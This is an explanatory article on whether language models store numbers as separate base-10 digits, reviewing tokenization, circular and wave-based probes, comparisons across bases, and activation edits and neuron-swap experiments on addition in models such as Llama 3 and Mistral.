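# Digit-by-digit, base-10 number representations in language models

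## How language models take in numbers, and two ways they could store them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To complete "147 + 255 =" correctly, it needs internal representations of 147 and 255, just as it needs one for every word. According to the digit-by-digit, base-10 hypothesis, when a model processes 375, its internal activity contains a 3 for the hundreds, a 7 for the tens and a 5 for the units, each of which can be read out separately, and not only a single value for the whole number. Levy and Geva (2024) state the hypothesis this way in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*.

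The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output. Arithmetic suits this kind of study because the correct answer and the value of every intermediate step are known. Most of the evidence comes from research between 2023 and 2025 on open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These results do not show the limit of what current systems can do.

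### Tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units that a model reads or writes in one step, and replaces each with an ID from a fixed vocabulary, so the model receives IDs rather than characters. Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, a compression procedure that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new unit. The procedure gives haphazard results on numbers. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, note that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not.

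Many developers have therefore set a fixed rule for how their tokenizers split numbers. A single-digit tokenizer makes every digit its own token. The first two Llama generations, Mistral and Gemma use this method. A three-digit tokenizer has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 use this one.

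| Number | Single-digit tokenizer | Three-digit tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 3, 7, 5 | 375 |
| 1234 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 123, 4 |
| 12345 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 123, 45 |

Models still split numbers in different ways. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Qwen3 splits them mostly into single digits and Olmo3 mainly into groups of three digits.

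When digits are grouped from the left, a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it. The token 123 stands for 1,230 in 1234 and for 12,300 in 12345. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module for Llama 3.1 8B, notes that which token holds a given digit, counting from the right, also depends on the length of the whole number, and that this is harder to learn than anything available at the token itself.

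The token IDs have no arithmetic relation to the numbers they represent. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) lists the IDs that Llama 3 assigns to 10, 11 and 12 as 605, 806 and 717. These IDs don't show that the three numbers are consecutive or that they all begin with a 1. Gemma, by contrast, receives 10 as a 1 followed by a 0.

### From token to hidden state

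The model looks up each ID in a table to get the token's embedding, a vector (list) of typically a few thousand numbers. Training sets the values in this table. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, stress that nothing in the procedure ties a number's embedding to the number's value. Anything the embedding of "375" reflects about the number's size has to come from the contexts in which "375" appears in the training text.

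The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. The vector that the model holds at one token after one layer is a hidden state. Layers do not overwrite it; each one adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the running total at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

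where $h_0$ is the embedding and the two terms in the bracket are the contributions of the two parts of layer $k$. Researchers also call this running total the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each of several attention heads computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, then adds information from those tokens to the current token's hidden state in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the hidden state into a larger set of values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and converts the result back into a vector that it adds to the hidden state. Each value in the larger set belongs to one neuron. A neuron becomes active when the hidden state matches a certain pattern, and it then shifts the hidden state in a direction specific to that neuron. After the last layer, the model converts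 the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It outputs one token, appends it to the text, and runs again.

If a model reads 375 one digit at a time, the hidden state at the last token begins as the embedding of 5 alone, and information about the 3 and the 7 can reach it only through attention. If the model reads 375 as a single token, one hidden state represents the whole number from the start, but the input doesn't show which digits make up the number.

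### Adding by columns

Digits matter for addition because of how carrying works. A digit position is the units, the tens, the hundreds and so on; number them from the right, starting at $i = 0$. The column sum $t_i$ is the sum of the operands' digits at position $i$. The incoming carry $c_i$ is what that column receives from the column to its right, and the units column receives nothing, so $c_0 = 0$. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the rest as a recursion:

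$$T_i = t_i + c_i, \qquad s_i = T_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor T_i / 10 \rfloor.$$

Each column's total is its column sum plus the incoming carry. The digit of the answer is the remainder when that total is divided by 10, and the outgoing carry is the total divided by 10, rounded down. The paper's example is 147 + 255 = 402.

| Digit position | Column sum | Incoming carry | Total | Digit | Outgoing carry |
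|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A cascading carry occurs when a column produces a carry only because it received one. With two operands, this requires the column's own digits to sum to exactly 9, since a sum of 8 or less produces no carry even with an incoming one, and a sum of 10 or more always produces one. In 147 + 253, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry from the ones column leads to another carry into the hundreds column, and the answer is 400. Since 147 + 252 is 399, changing the last digit of one operand by one changes every digit of the answer.

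On paper this causes no trouble, because people work from right to left. A language model writes the leading digit first. A single-digit model has to commit to the 4 of 402 before it has written the 0 or the 2, although the 4 depends on a carry that started in the units. A three-digit model writes 402 as one token and so needs all three columns settled at once. (A model can get around this by writing out the columns as intermediate text; the difficulty concerns answers it gives directly.)

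### The value code and the digit code

A hidden state could hold a number in two obvious ways. Under a value code, the model stores the number as one quantity. In the simplest version, 375 lies slightly past 374 and slightly before 376 along a direction in the space of hidden states. Under a digit code, the hidden state has a separate component for each digit position, with ten possible settings per component. The specific proposal is that these settings lie around a circle. Levy and Geva use the terms "value space" and "digit space" for the two kinds of code.

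With a value code, the model can add two numbers by adding two lengths, without columns or carries. But to tell all the numbers from 0 to 999 apart, it has to distinguish a thousand levels of a single quantity. With a digit code it only has to distinguish ten levels for each of three digits, though it then has to handle carries in some form. Levy and Geva offer this greater tolerance for error as a reason why a model might come to use digits. If a calculation disturbs a stored value of 120 by 1%, the model may read it as 121. The same relative disturbance to separately stored digits is too small to turn any of them into a neighbouring digit, so a later step can restore the exact number.

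The two codes should also produce different mistakes. In another of Levy and Geva's examples, the correct sum is 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833. Small noise on a value code should produce near misses such as 834 or 831. A fault in one stored digit should produce something like 823 or 633, which each differ from the right answer in only one digit but are off by 10 and 200. In general, a fault at position $i$ shifts the number by a multiple of $10^i$, and nothing makes a fault in the hundreds less likely than one in the units. Levy and Geva started from the observation that models' mistakes tend to be scattered in this way.

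A single wrong answer is weak evidence for either hypothesis, however. 834 differs from 833 in just one digit, so a digit code can produce that error too. The spread of errors over many problems distinguishes the hypotheses better, perhaps most clearly when the correct answer is next to or at a round number. If the correct result is 400, slight noise in a value code can give 399, which has all three digits wrong, while a digit code would need three simultaneous faults to produce the same answer.

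A single-digit error does not always mean that a digit was stored badly, either. In the sum above, the units column adds up to 23, so it passes a carry of 2 to the tens column, which adds up to 11 before the carry. If the model used a carry of 1 instead, the tens total would be 12 and the answer 823, even if the model had stored every operand digit perfectly. A wrong carry cannot explain 633. The hundreds column adds up to 7 before any carry, and the carry with four operands is at most 3, so a wrong carry could make the hundreds digit 7, 9 or 0, but not 6.

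A hidden state can also hold both codes at once, storing a number's approximate magnitude alongside its exact digits. Levy and Geva leave open the possibility that models hold several redundant representations of the same number.

In a single-digit model, a digit code would not be very surprising, since the digits arrive one at a time and the hidden states might simply retain them. It is much less expected in a model that receives 375 as a single token with an arbitrary ID. Such a model could treat its thousand number tokens as unrelated words, or arrange them by size. To represent the tens digit 7 separately, it must have learned from usage that 375 shares something with 70 and 171 that it does not share with 385. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of digit-wise processing, therefore concentrates on models with multi-digit tokens, where any such processing must be a property of the model's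 internal structure and not just a result of how the tokenizer splits the text.

### What a probe can show

Wrong answers are indirect evidence of how a language model stores numbers. A more direct method is to look for the digits in its hidden states with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from those states. To probe for the tens digit, a researcher runs the language model on many numbers, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer for each, and labels it with the correct tens digit. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are learned during training, and $g$ is a fixed function that turns $Wh + b$ into a prediction.

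Testing the probe on unseen numbers is essential. Hidden states often have several thousand components, while there are only a thousand numbers below 1000, so even a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, on the numbers it trains on. One safeguard that Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers* is to train a second probe on randomised labels and measure how much better the real probe does.

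The probe should also be simple. The tens digit of $x$ is $\lfloor x/10 \rfloor \bmod 10$, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it from a pure value code, and its success would then not be evidence of a digit code. Failure is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot decode.

Even a simple probe that passes every test shows only that the information is present. Belinkov attributes this limit to the method itself, because the researcher trains the probe separately from the language model, and probing doesn't test whether the model's later layers use the information it finds. Barez and colleagues add that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Such leftovers are plausible with a single-digit tokenizer, because the digits were already in the input.

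To show that the model uses the digits, researchers need an intervention, which means changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If the model computes with a stored tens digit, then changing the 7 in its representation of 375 to a 2 should make it produce the output it would give for 325. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model uses the digit. If erasing the digit leaves the answer unchanged, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the model may have a second copy.

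## Reading each digit from a circle in the hidden state

The main evidence for the digit code is a probing experiment that Levy and Geva presented at NAACL 2025. They trained a separate probe for each digit position, assuming that the ten possible values of a digit lie around a circle, like the hours on a ten-hour clock.

### The circular probe

For a digit $t$ in base $b$, the target is a point on the unit circle:

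$$\text{circle}_b(t) = [\cos(2\pi t/b),\ \sin(2\pi t/b)].$$

In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle, with 0 at 0 degrees, 1 at 36 degrees, and so on up to 9 at 324 degrees. This makes 9 and 0 neighbours, whereas they would be at opposite ends of a straight scale.

The probe itself is a matrix $P$ with two rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. Multiplying a hidden state by $P$ gives a point in a plane. Training chooses the matrix that brings these points as close as possible to their targets, measured by squared distance:

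$$P^{\ell}_{i,b} = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_{(h^\ell,\, x_i)} \left\| P' h^\ell - \text{circle}_b(x_i) \right\|^2.$$

The sum runs over the training numbers, $h^\ell$ is the hidden state of a number $x$ after layer $\ell$, and $x_i$ is the digit of $x$ at position $i$. Each combination of digit position, layer and base has its own matrix. The digit read from a new hidden state is the angle of the point $P^{\ell}_{i,b}h^\ell$, multiplied by $b/2\pi$ and rounded to the nearest digit. The point's distance from the centre does not affect the reading.

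In 375, the tens digit is 7, so the target angle is 252 degrees, at the point (−0.31, −0.95). If the probe maps the hidden state to (−0.25, −0.90), the angle is about 254.5 degrees. Dividing by 36 gives 7.07, which rounds to 7. Any angle between 234 and 270 degrees would give the same digit. The hundreds probe has to land near 108 degrees to give a 3, and the units probe near 180 degrees to give a 5. Placing the three digits side by side gives 375.

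Levy and Geva also tried linear probes, which showed similar trends but recovered the numbers less well. This is one reason they prefer the circle. Another is a set of plots made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using digit labels. In layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, the hidden states of 0 to 999 fall on two half-circles, one for the whole range and one for 0 to 99, and the numbers increase clockwise along both. When Levy and Geva averaged the layer 5 states of all numbers with the same tens digit, the ten averages also formed a circular pattern. The plots are suggestive at best, since a bent number line would also look like an arc.

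### What the probes recovered

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B, which has a three-digit tokenizer, and Mistral 7B, which has a single-digit one. They gave each model the numbers up to 2000 without any surrounding text and saved the hidden state at each number's last token after every layer. For each base, they trained the probes on 1,800 randomly chosen numbers and kept 200 for validation. A number counted as correct only if the probes got every digit right.

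Only the scores on the 200 unseen numbers count, because the hidden states of both models have more components (4,096) than there were training numbers. On those 200, the base-10 probes recovered the whole number 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over the layers from 3 on. In the best single layer the figures were 96% for Llama and 100% for Mistral. (They also used the fitted planes to edit digits while Llama was running, with partial success.)

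The averages leave out the earliest layers because the last token of a longer number holds only part of that number until attention has brought in the rest. This affects Llama as well as Mistral, because Llama receives the numbers from 1000 to 2000, half the set, as two tokens, the second of which is just the units digit. Llama's 91% therefore combines the surprising case, where the probes have to recover three digits from a single token with an arbitrary ID, with the case where the units digit was already its own token. Levy and Geva don't give separate scores, but even if every failure had been among the single-token numbers, the probes would still have recovered roughly 82% of those.

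The three digits also differ in how strongly they support a digit code. The hundreds digit stays the same for a hundred numbers in a row, and the training set contained nine tenths of all the numbers. A probe could therefore learn roughly where the 300s lie and get the 3 of 375 from the number's approximate size, without any digit code. The units digit changes at every step, so the nearest numbers, 374 and 376, both have a different units digit from 375. The units digit, and to a lesser extent the tens digit, therefore makes the result hard to explain by size alone. A number counted as correct only if every digit was right, so the units digit must have been read correctly at least as often as the whole number.

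Levy and Geva then applied the same probes to number words without retraining them. For the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6% (35 of 51 words) in layer 14. These inputs contain no numerals, so the probes detect something that isn't tied to the numeral tokens they were trained on. But English number words are also decimal ("twenty-two" is two tens and a two), and a model could carry that structure over from the words without working out a quantity.

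### Comparing base 10 with other bases

Levy and Geva repeated the whole procedure for 14 other bases and treated the results as a baseline. Most of the scores for these bases are below 0.2. The table gives a selection of scores, averaged over the layers from 3 on. The second and third columns, which follow from the arithmetic of each base and are not from the paper, show why the scores are not directly comparable.

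| Base | Digits needed for 1999 | Angular error a digit tolerates | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 90° | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 60° | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 6 | 45° | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 36° | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 4 | 25.7° | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 4 | 20° | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4 | 18° | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 4 | 16.4° | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 14 | 3 | 12.9° | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.18° | 0.00 | 0.01 |
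| 2000 | 1 | 0.09° | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whole-number accuracy is lower in small bases because more digits have to be right at once. If every base-2 probe were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all 11 digits would be right only $0.9^{11}$, or 31%, of the time. The same accuracy per digit would give 66% for the four digits in base 10. Under the same assumptions, Llama's whole-number accuracy of 0.16 in base 2 corresponds to about 85% per digit, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

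Large bases have the opposite problem. In base 2000 the whole number is one digit, and the 2,000 possible values are only 0.18 degrees apart, so an error of more than 0.09 degrees gives the wrong number. In base 10 the limit is 18 degrees. A probe that placed 375 at the angle for 380 would be less than one degree off, which is a very good estimate of the number's size, but it would score zero in base 2000. So the failure in base 2000 (under 1% on average, and 2% or 3% in the best layer) is evidence against an exact value laid out on a single circle, but only very weak evidence against an approximate one.

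The comparison with neighbouring bases still favours base 10. Bases 9 and 11 also need four digits for 1999 and tolerate almost the same angular error, so neither digit count nor error tolerance can explain why Llama's score falls from 0.91 in base 10 to 0.07 and 0.08 in these two bases. Bases 13 and 14 need only three digits and do no better. The gap remains when the best layer is chosen for each base. Mistral then reaches 0.23 in base 9 and 0.29 in base 11, against 1.00 in base 10. These comparisons use the same hidden states and probes with the same number of parameters. Only the labels differ, so the comparisons serve much the same purpose as a control with randomised labels.

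Circular probes can also fail on base 10 itself. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes a test on the embeddings of the number tokens 0 to 999 in models trained on addition. The probe mapped each embedding to a circle and picked the nearest of ten anchor directions as the last digit. It was right for 84% of held-out numbers in a model trained on 9-digit addition, but for only 11%, about chance, in a model trained on 3-digit addition. A good score therefore reflects something about the model, not just the flexibility of the method.

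Base 5 is more awkward, but part of its score is easy to explain. Because 5 divides 10, the last digit of a number in base 5 depends only on its last decimal digit. The same is true in base 2, but in base 3 the last digit depends on every decimal digit. Consistent with this, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even when the question is about months.

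The other base-5 digits are harder to account for. The second digit from the right, for example, counts fives. If the decimal tens digit is $a$, this digit is $2a \bmod 5$ when the units digit is below 5, and one step further round the circle when the units digit is 5 or more. For 30 it is 1, and for 35 it is 2. If the hidden state held only separate decimal digits, the linear probe could only add a contribution from the tens digit to one from the units digit. But one step round a circle points in a different direction from each starting position, so no single contribution from the units digit would be right for all ten tens digits. The best linear fit would land halfway between the two candidates and be right about half the time. The whole number can't be right more often than any one of its digits, so the base-5 score should be no higher than about 0.5.

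The actual averages are 0.67 and 0.72, and in Mistral's best layer the base-5 probes recovered 98% of the numbers. So besides a separate circle for each decimal digit, the hidden states must also contain something that depends on the tens and units digits jointly. The base-10 result still holds, because base 10 scores highest in both models.

### Reading the whole value after all

Levy and Geva concluded that one can recover a number's digits from the hidden state but not its exact value. Earlier work with linear probes was consistent with this, since the probes' predictions followed the true values closely but were rarely exact. But Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, have since used a different kind of probe to recover whole values from 0 to 999 with near-perfect accuracy.

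Kadlčík and colleagues studied the input embeddings, before any layer has acted on them, in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models have one token for each number from 0 to 999, so each number has exactly one embedding, and a probe has to identify numbers that were not in its training examples. The researchers therefore built the expected structure into the probe. It gives every number a pattern of combined sine and cosine waves and picks the number whose pattern best fits the embedding. Probes that read the value from a linear or logarithmic scale did consistently worse. As a check, the researchers shuffled the embeddings and, separately, replaced them with random vectors, and accuracy fell to zero in both cases.

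So the exact value can be read, at least from the embeddings. This is limited evidence for the value code, because a number can also be worked out from its three digits, and waves that repeat every 10 or 100 numbers carry information about digits. Levy and Geva's base-2000 probe was also restricted to one plane, while the probe of Kadlčík and colleagues uses 100 dimensions. Their result does rule out the stronger interpretation of the base-2000 failure, that the hidden states hold digits but not enough information to determine the number.

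OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05% of the addition problems wrong. A model can evidently add well without a regular pattern in its embeddings, although OLMo's later layers may build this structure.

### Earlier signs of the last digit

In work first released in 2023, Gould and colleagues studied successor heads, which are attention heads that help a model move from one item in an ordered series to the next, such as from 4 to 5. They found that features for a number's remainder modulo 10, which is its units digit, underlie this step in models of different designs and sizes. Levy and Geva cite this work and point out that it did not look beyond the units digit.

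Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, found similar traces in DistilGPT2, a very small model with six layers. The paper studies how the model continues sequences such as "147 148 149", which it does almost perfectly. The tokenizer has a single token for each number from 0 to 361 when preceded by a space. Teplica applied principal component analysis to the embeddings of these tokens and found that each of the first ten components combines a slow drift with a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers. Much of that pattern consists of spikes at the multiples of 10.

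The results for individual neurons were more mixed. Teplica switched off neurons one at a time to find the roughly 0.5% that matter most for counting. In about a third of these, repetition in base 10 described most of the behaviour. One neuron in layer 1, for example, responds much more strongly to numbers ending in 1 than to others. Another third varied mainly at low frequencies. One of those was active mostly for numbers below 30 and between 90 and 140, which looks more like a coarse measure of size. Teplica concluded that there was "moderate evidence" for periodic representations, with a clear preference for periods related to 10. These results don't establish separate tens or hundreds digits, because a feature that repeats every 10 numbers gives only the units digit. Levy and Geva also read the higher digits.

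### Newer models and other kinds of numbers

Later work has looked for the same structure in other places, usually with a different method, so there are few exact replications. The closest is *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), which describes using circular probes on Gemma 2 2B to read a digit of the answer the model was about to produce, rather than the input numbers. The digits form clear clusters arranged in a circle, and this structure is sharper in deeper layers.

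A digit that the model has to compute can be much harder to read than one it was given. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses linear probes to read last digits from the hidden state where Llama 3.2 1B starts its answer to an addition problem. In the model without special numerical training, the probes were 87.0% and 98.1% accurate for the last digits of the two operands but only 12.7% accurate for the last digit of the sum, where guessing gives about 10%. Extra training on numerical targets made the sum's last digit highly readable. The accuracy of the model's answers still collapsed on longer numbers, so the readable digit was not enough to make it follow the addition procedure.

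The most recent test casts some doubt on how many models have such clear circles. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, a model that accepts both text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. They searched a late layer for the directions that control answers between 0 and 99, then measured how much of that control came from the most periodic ones. The 11 most periodic directions accounted for 23% of the effect in Gemma 4, while the figure was 84% in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that Levy and Geva used. These figures measure influence on the answer, not how well a probe can read a digit, so they don't contradict the probing results. They do suggest that Llama may be unusual in how much it relies on periodic directions. Juan and colleagues attribute the difference to newer multimodal models spreading the information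 more widely.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) concludes that digit structure is real but secondary to a number's size. The paper compares the distances between the hidden states of different numbers. The logarithm of a number's size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in these distances, while its digit count explained only 8% to 15%. However, digit count does not distinguish 375 from 812, so the comparison does not measure the circles directly. A digit can also be easy to read while having little effect on overall distances, because a circular probe needs only two dimensions out of thousands.

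Another limitation is that Levy and Geva probed numbers on their own, whereas models mostly process numbers inside sentences. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested six models from three families on numbers in ordinary text about dates, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. Their wave-based probes recovered the whole value of unseen numbers with over 80% accuracy in nearly all cases, and over 90% in most. Accuracy was lower mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both. Levy and Geva's circular digit probes might also transfer poorly to numbers in running text.

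Štefánik and colleagues extended the range to numbers between $10^3$ and $10^{18}$ and tried to recover every three-digit group from the last token alone. In Llama 3.2 1B, they recovered the group just before the last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. Levy and Geva's range of 2,000 is well within the lengths that are easy to recover.

Levy and Geva tested only natural numbers and expected the digit code to extend to fractions. Results on decimals and negative numbers don't settle whether it does. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) used probes on the hidden state to estimate values between −1 and 1 that a model was about to write when continuing a time series. The estimates were accurate, and in a wider test the probes predicted the order of magnitude with over 90% accuracy. But the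 probes estimated each value as a single quantity, and the paper scores them by squared error. An estimate of 0.49 for a true value of 0.50 therefore counts as nearly perfect, although both digits after the decimal point are wrong.

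## Whether the model uses the digits: editing them and watching the answer

Probes show that a hidden state contains a number's digits, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses them.

### Turning a digit half way round its circle

Levy and Geva used their circular probes to edit numbers in Llama 3 8B. Each probe places a digit on a circle, and reversing the sign of both coordinates moves it to the opposite side, so a digit $v$ should become $v + 5 \pmod{10}$. Flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325, and flipping the units digit should give 370.

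Levy and Geva gave the model prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with 375. At layer 3, they reversed the components of the number's hidden state along the probe's two directions, then let the rest of the run continue as usual. They chose layer 3 because the probes already work well there and the number should not yet have reached the last token, where the model produces its answer. They repeated the edit for every number from 0 to 999, once per digit.

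| Flipped digit | Exactly the intended number | "Close" to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

For comparison, replacing the number with a random one would give the intended result 0.1% of the time. Editing along a single direction for the number's value gave exactly the intended result in less than 1% of cases.

Both comparisons make the digit edit look better than it is, because a random number has to match in all three digits, whereas an edit that changes only one digit leaves the other two correct. A stricter baseline is an edit that replaces the chosen digit with a random one and leaves the others alone. It would be exact 10% of the time, and within one of the intended digit 30% of the time (counting 0 and 9 as neighbours). For the tens digit, the digit edit's exact result is no better than this baseline. The 15% for the other two digits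 is a small gain, but it is above chance, since the baseline would give about 100 hits in 1,000 numbers, plus or minus 20, and the digit edit gave about 150.

The "close" results are stronger, although their definition is unclear. Levy and Geva count an answer as close if it is nearer to the intended number than an error of one in the flipped digit would be. Read literally, this definition would allow only exact answers to be close for the units digit, so the two rates in the last row would have to be equal. Their example of a close result is a digit that is off by one, so the figures presumably include such errors. The criterion then covers about 200 numbers for the hundreds digit. If the target is 875, for example, 812 counts as close although its last two digits are wrong. A random hundreds digit would still meet the criterion at most 30% of the time, whatever the other digits were, which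 is well below the observed rates of 47% to 50%.

So the edit pushes digits towards the opposite side of the circle, but it doesn't single out the right one. For the units digit, 15% of the answers hit the target and 35% were off by one, or about 17% for each neighbour. A leftover signal for whether the number is odd or even could explain this. Adding 5 always switches a number between odd and even, while adding 4 or 6 does not, so the leftover signal would favour the two neighbours. This is speculation, but Feucht and colleagues did find two neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to whether a sum is odd or even. When they switched both off, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

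Levy and Geva also made the edit very strong, multiplying the reversed components by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that if the model represents a number in several ways, strengthening one representation would give it more weight. Feucht and colleagues needed a factor of 10 to steer sums in Llama 3.1 8B with a similar method, and took this as a sign that the edited features may not fully override the rest of the computation. Factors this large may also create hidden states unlike any the model produces by itself, which makes failures hard to interpret.

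Levy and Geva conclude that the circles have a causal role, but allow that the model may have passed some information on before layer 3. Adding 0, as their prompt does, only requires the model to repeat a number, so even a perfect result would not have shown that it adds digit by digit.

### Editing a digit of the answer

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, edited the digits of a sum instead of an input. The experiments used three-digit addition in Llama 3 8B, which wrote each answer as one token. Yan first looked for the layer at which the last token's hidden state determines the answer. Copying this state from one problem to another never transferred the first problem's answer at layer 16 or earlier, and always did from layer 17 on. Switching off attention from layer 18 on left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, so in the later layers this single hidden state holds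 everything needed for the sum.

To change a sum from 423 to 453, Yan used a direction for each tens digit. The direction for 5 is the average hidden state of sums with hundreds digit 4 and tens digit 5, minus the average for sums with hundreds digit 4 and any other tens digit. Yan subtracted the direction for 2, added the direction for 5, and counted the edit as a success only if the model answered exactly 453.

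Such edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit, but mostly failed when the hundreds digit differed. Edits to units digits also mostly failed when the tens digit differed. Yan largely repaired the failed edits by first rotating the directions with a rotation fitted to the new context. Random rotations and rotations fitted to the wrong context did not help.

The ten digits thus keep the same arrangement relative to one another, but the orientation of the whole arrangement depends on the next higher digit. This dependence grows through the layers. For directions that represent the sum of the two units digits, the average similarity between contexts (1 means identical) fell from 0.94 in layer 17 to 0.41 in layer 28.

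In the strictest form of the digit code, the direction for "tens digit 5" would be the same for every hundreds digit. Yan's results rule that out for answers in the late layers of this model. They don't contradict Levy and Geva's probing results, in which a single tens probe worked across all hundreds digits, because those probes read numbers the model had received rather than its answers.

A model that writes one digit at a time also has to keep information about digits it has not written yet. Juan and colleagues split the hidden state into a part that directly determines the current digit and a latent part that does not, then combined the two parts from different answers. When the answers began with different digits, the next digit the model wrote followed the first part, and changing only the latent part did not redirect it as much. The latent part affected how the number continued. An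 edit could therefore aim for a hybrid such as 57, with the 5 from one answer and the 7 from another.

### Neurons for each digit position

These edits show where digits influence an answer, but not how the model adds them. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that compute each digit position of the answer separately. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which write a three-digit answer as one token, and Gemma 2 9B, which writes it digit by digit. Each problem added or subtracted three-digit numbers without carries and followed one solved example.

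The researchers began by measuring how closely each neuron follows the digits at one position. For the units digit, they sorted the problems by their pair of units digits. The problems 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 belong to the same class, because all three have 7 + 1 in the units column. If a neuron helps to add the units, its activation should be similar within a class and differ between classes. The Fisher score expresses this as a ratio:

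$$F_{i,d} = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_{i,c} - \mu_i)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_{i,c}^2}.$$

Here $i$ is the neuron, $d$ is the digit position, and $c$ is a class of problems with the same digit pair at that position. Each class contains $n_c$ problems, on which the neuron's activation has mean $\mu_{i,c}$ and variance $\sigma_{i,c}^2$. The neuron's mean activation over all problems is $\mu_i$. The numerator measures variation between classes, and the denominator measures variation within them. At a score of 1, the digit pair accounts for half of the neuron's total variation.

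The group for each position consisted of all neurons that scored above a threshold. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and reported the one that worked best in the later test. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the best thresholds were 0.6 for the units, 0.5 for the tens and 0.9 for the hundreds. A neuron could therefore join the tens group even if two thirds of its variation was unrelated to the tens digits. The selected neurons still scored far above chance. A neuron unrelated to the digits would score only about 0.06, given 1,000 problems and the 55 digit pairs that can occur in the units or tens column without a carry.

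The test copied activations from one problem into another. The model answers 578 to 347 + 231 and 773 to 261 + 512. The researchers ran the first problem but gave the neurons in the units group their activations from the second. If this group produces only the units digit, the answer should combine the 57 of 578 with the final 3 of 773, and the model did answer 573.

Each test used 200 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair shared one operand and differed in every digit of the other. In Llama 3 8B, the swap covered layers 15 to 24 when the second operand differed. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changed to exactly the predicted hybrid.

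| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

When the first operand differed instead, the rates for addition in Llama 3 8B were 42.5%, 38.5% and 58.5%.

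If the swap changed the digit to one of the other nine at random, it would produce the predicted digit 11% of the time. Most of the rates are far above this, so the evidence is considerably stronger than that from Levy and Geva's edit. The problems also require real addition.

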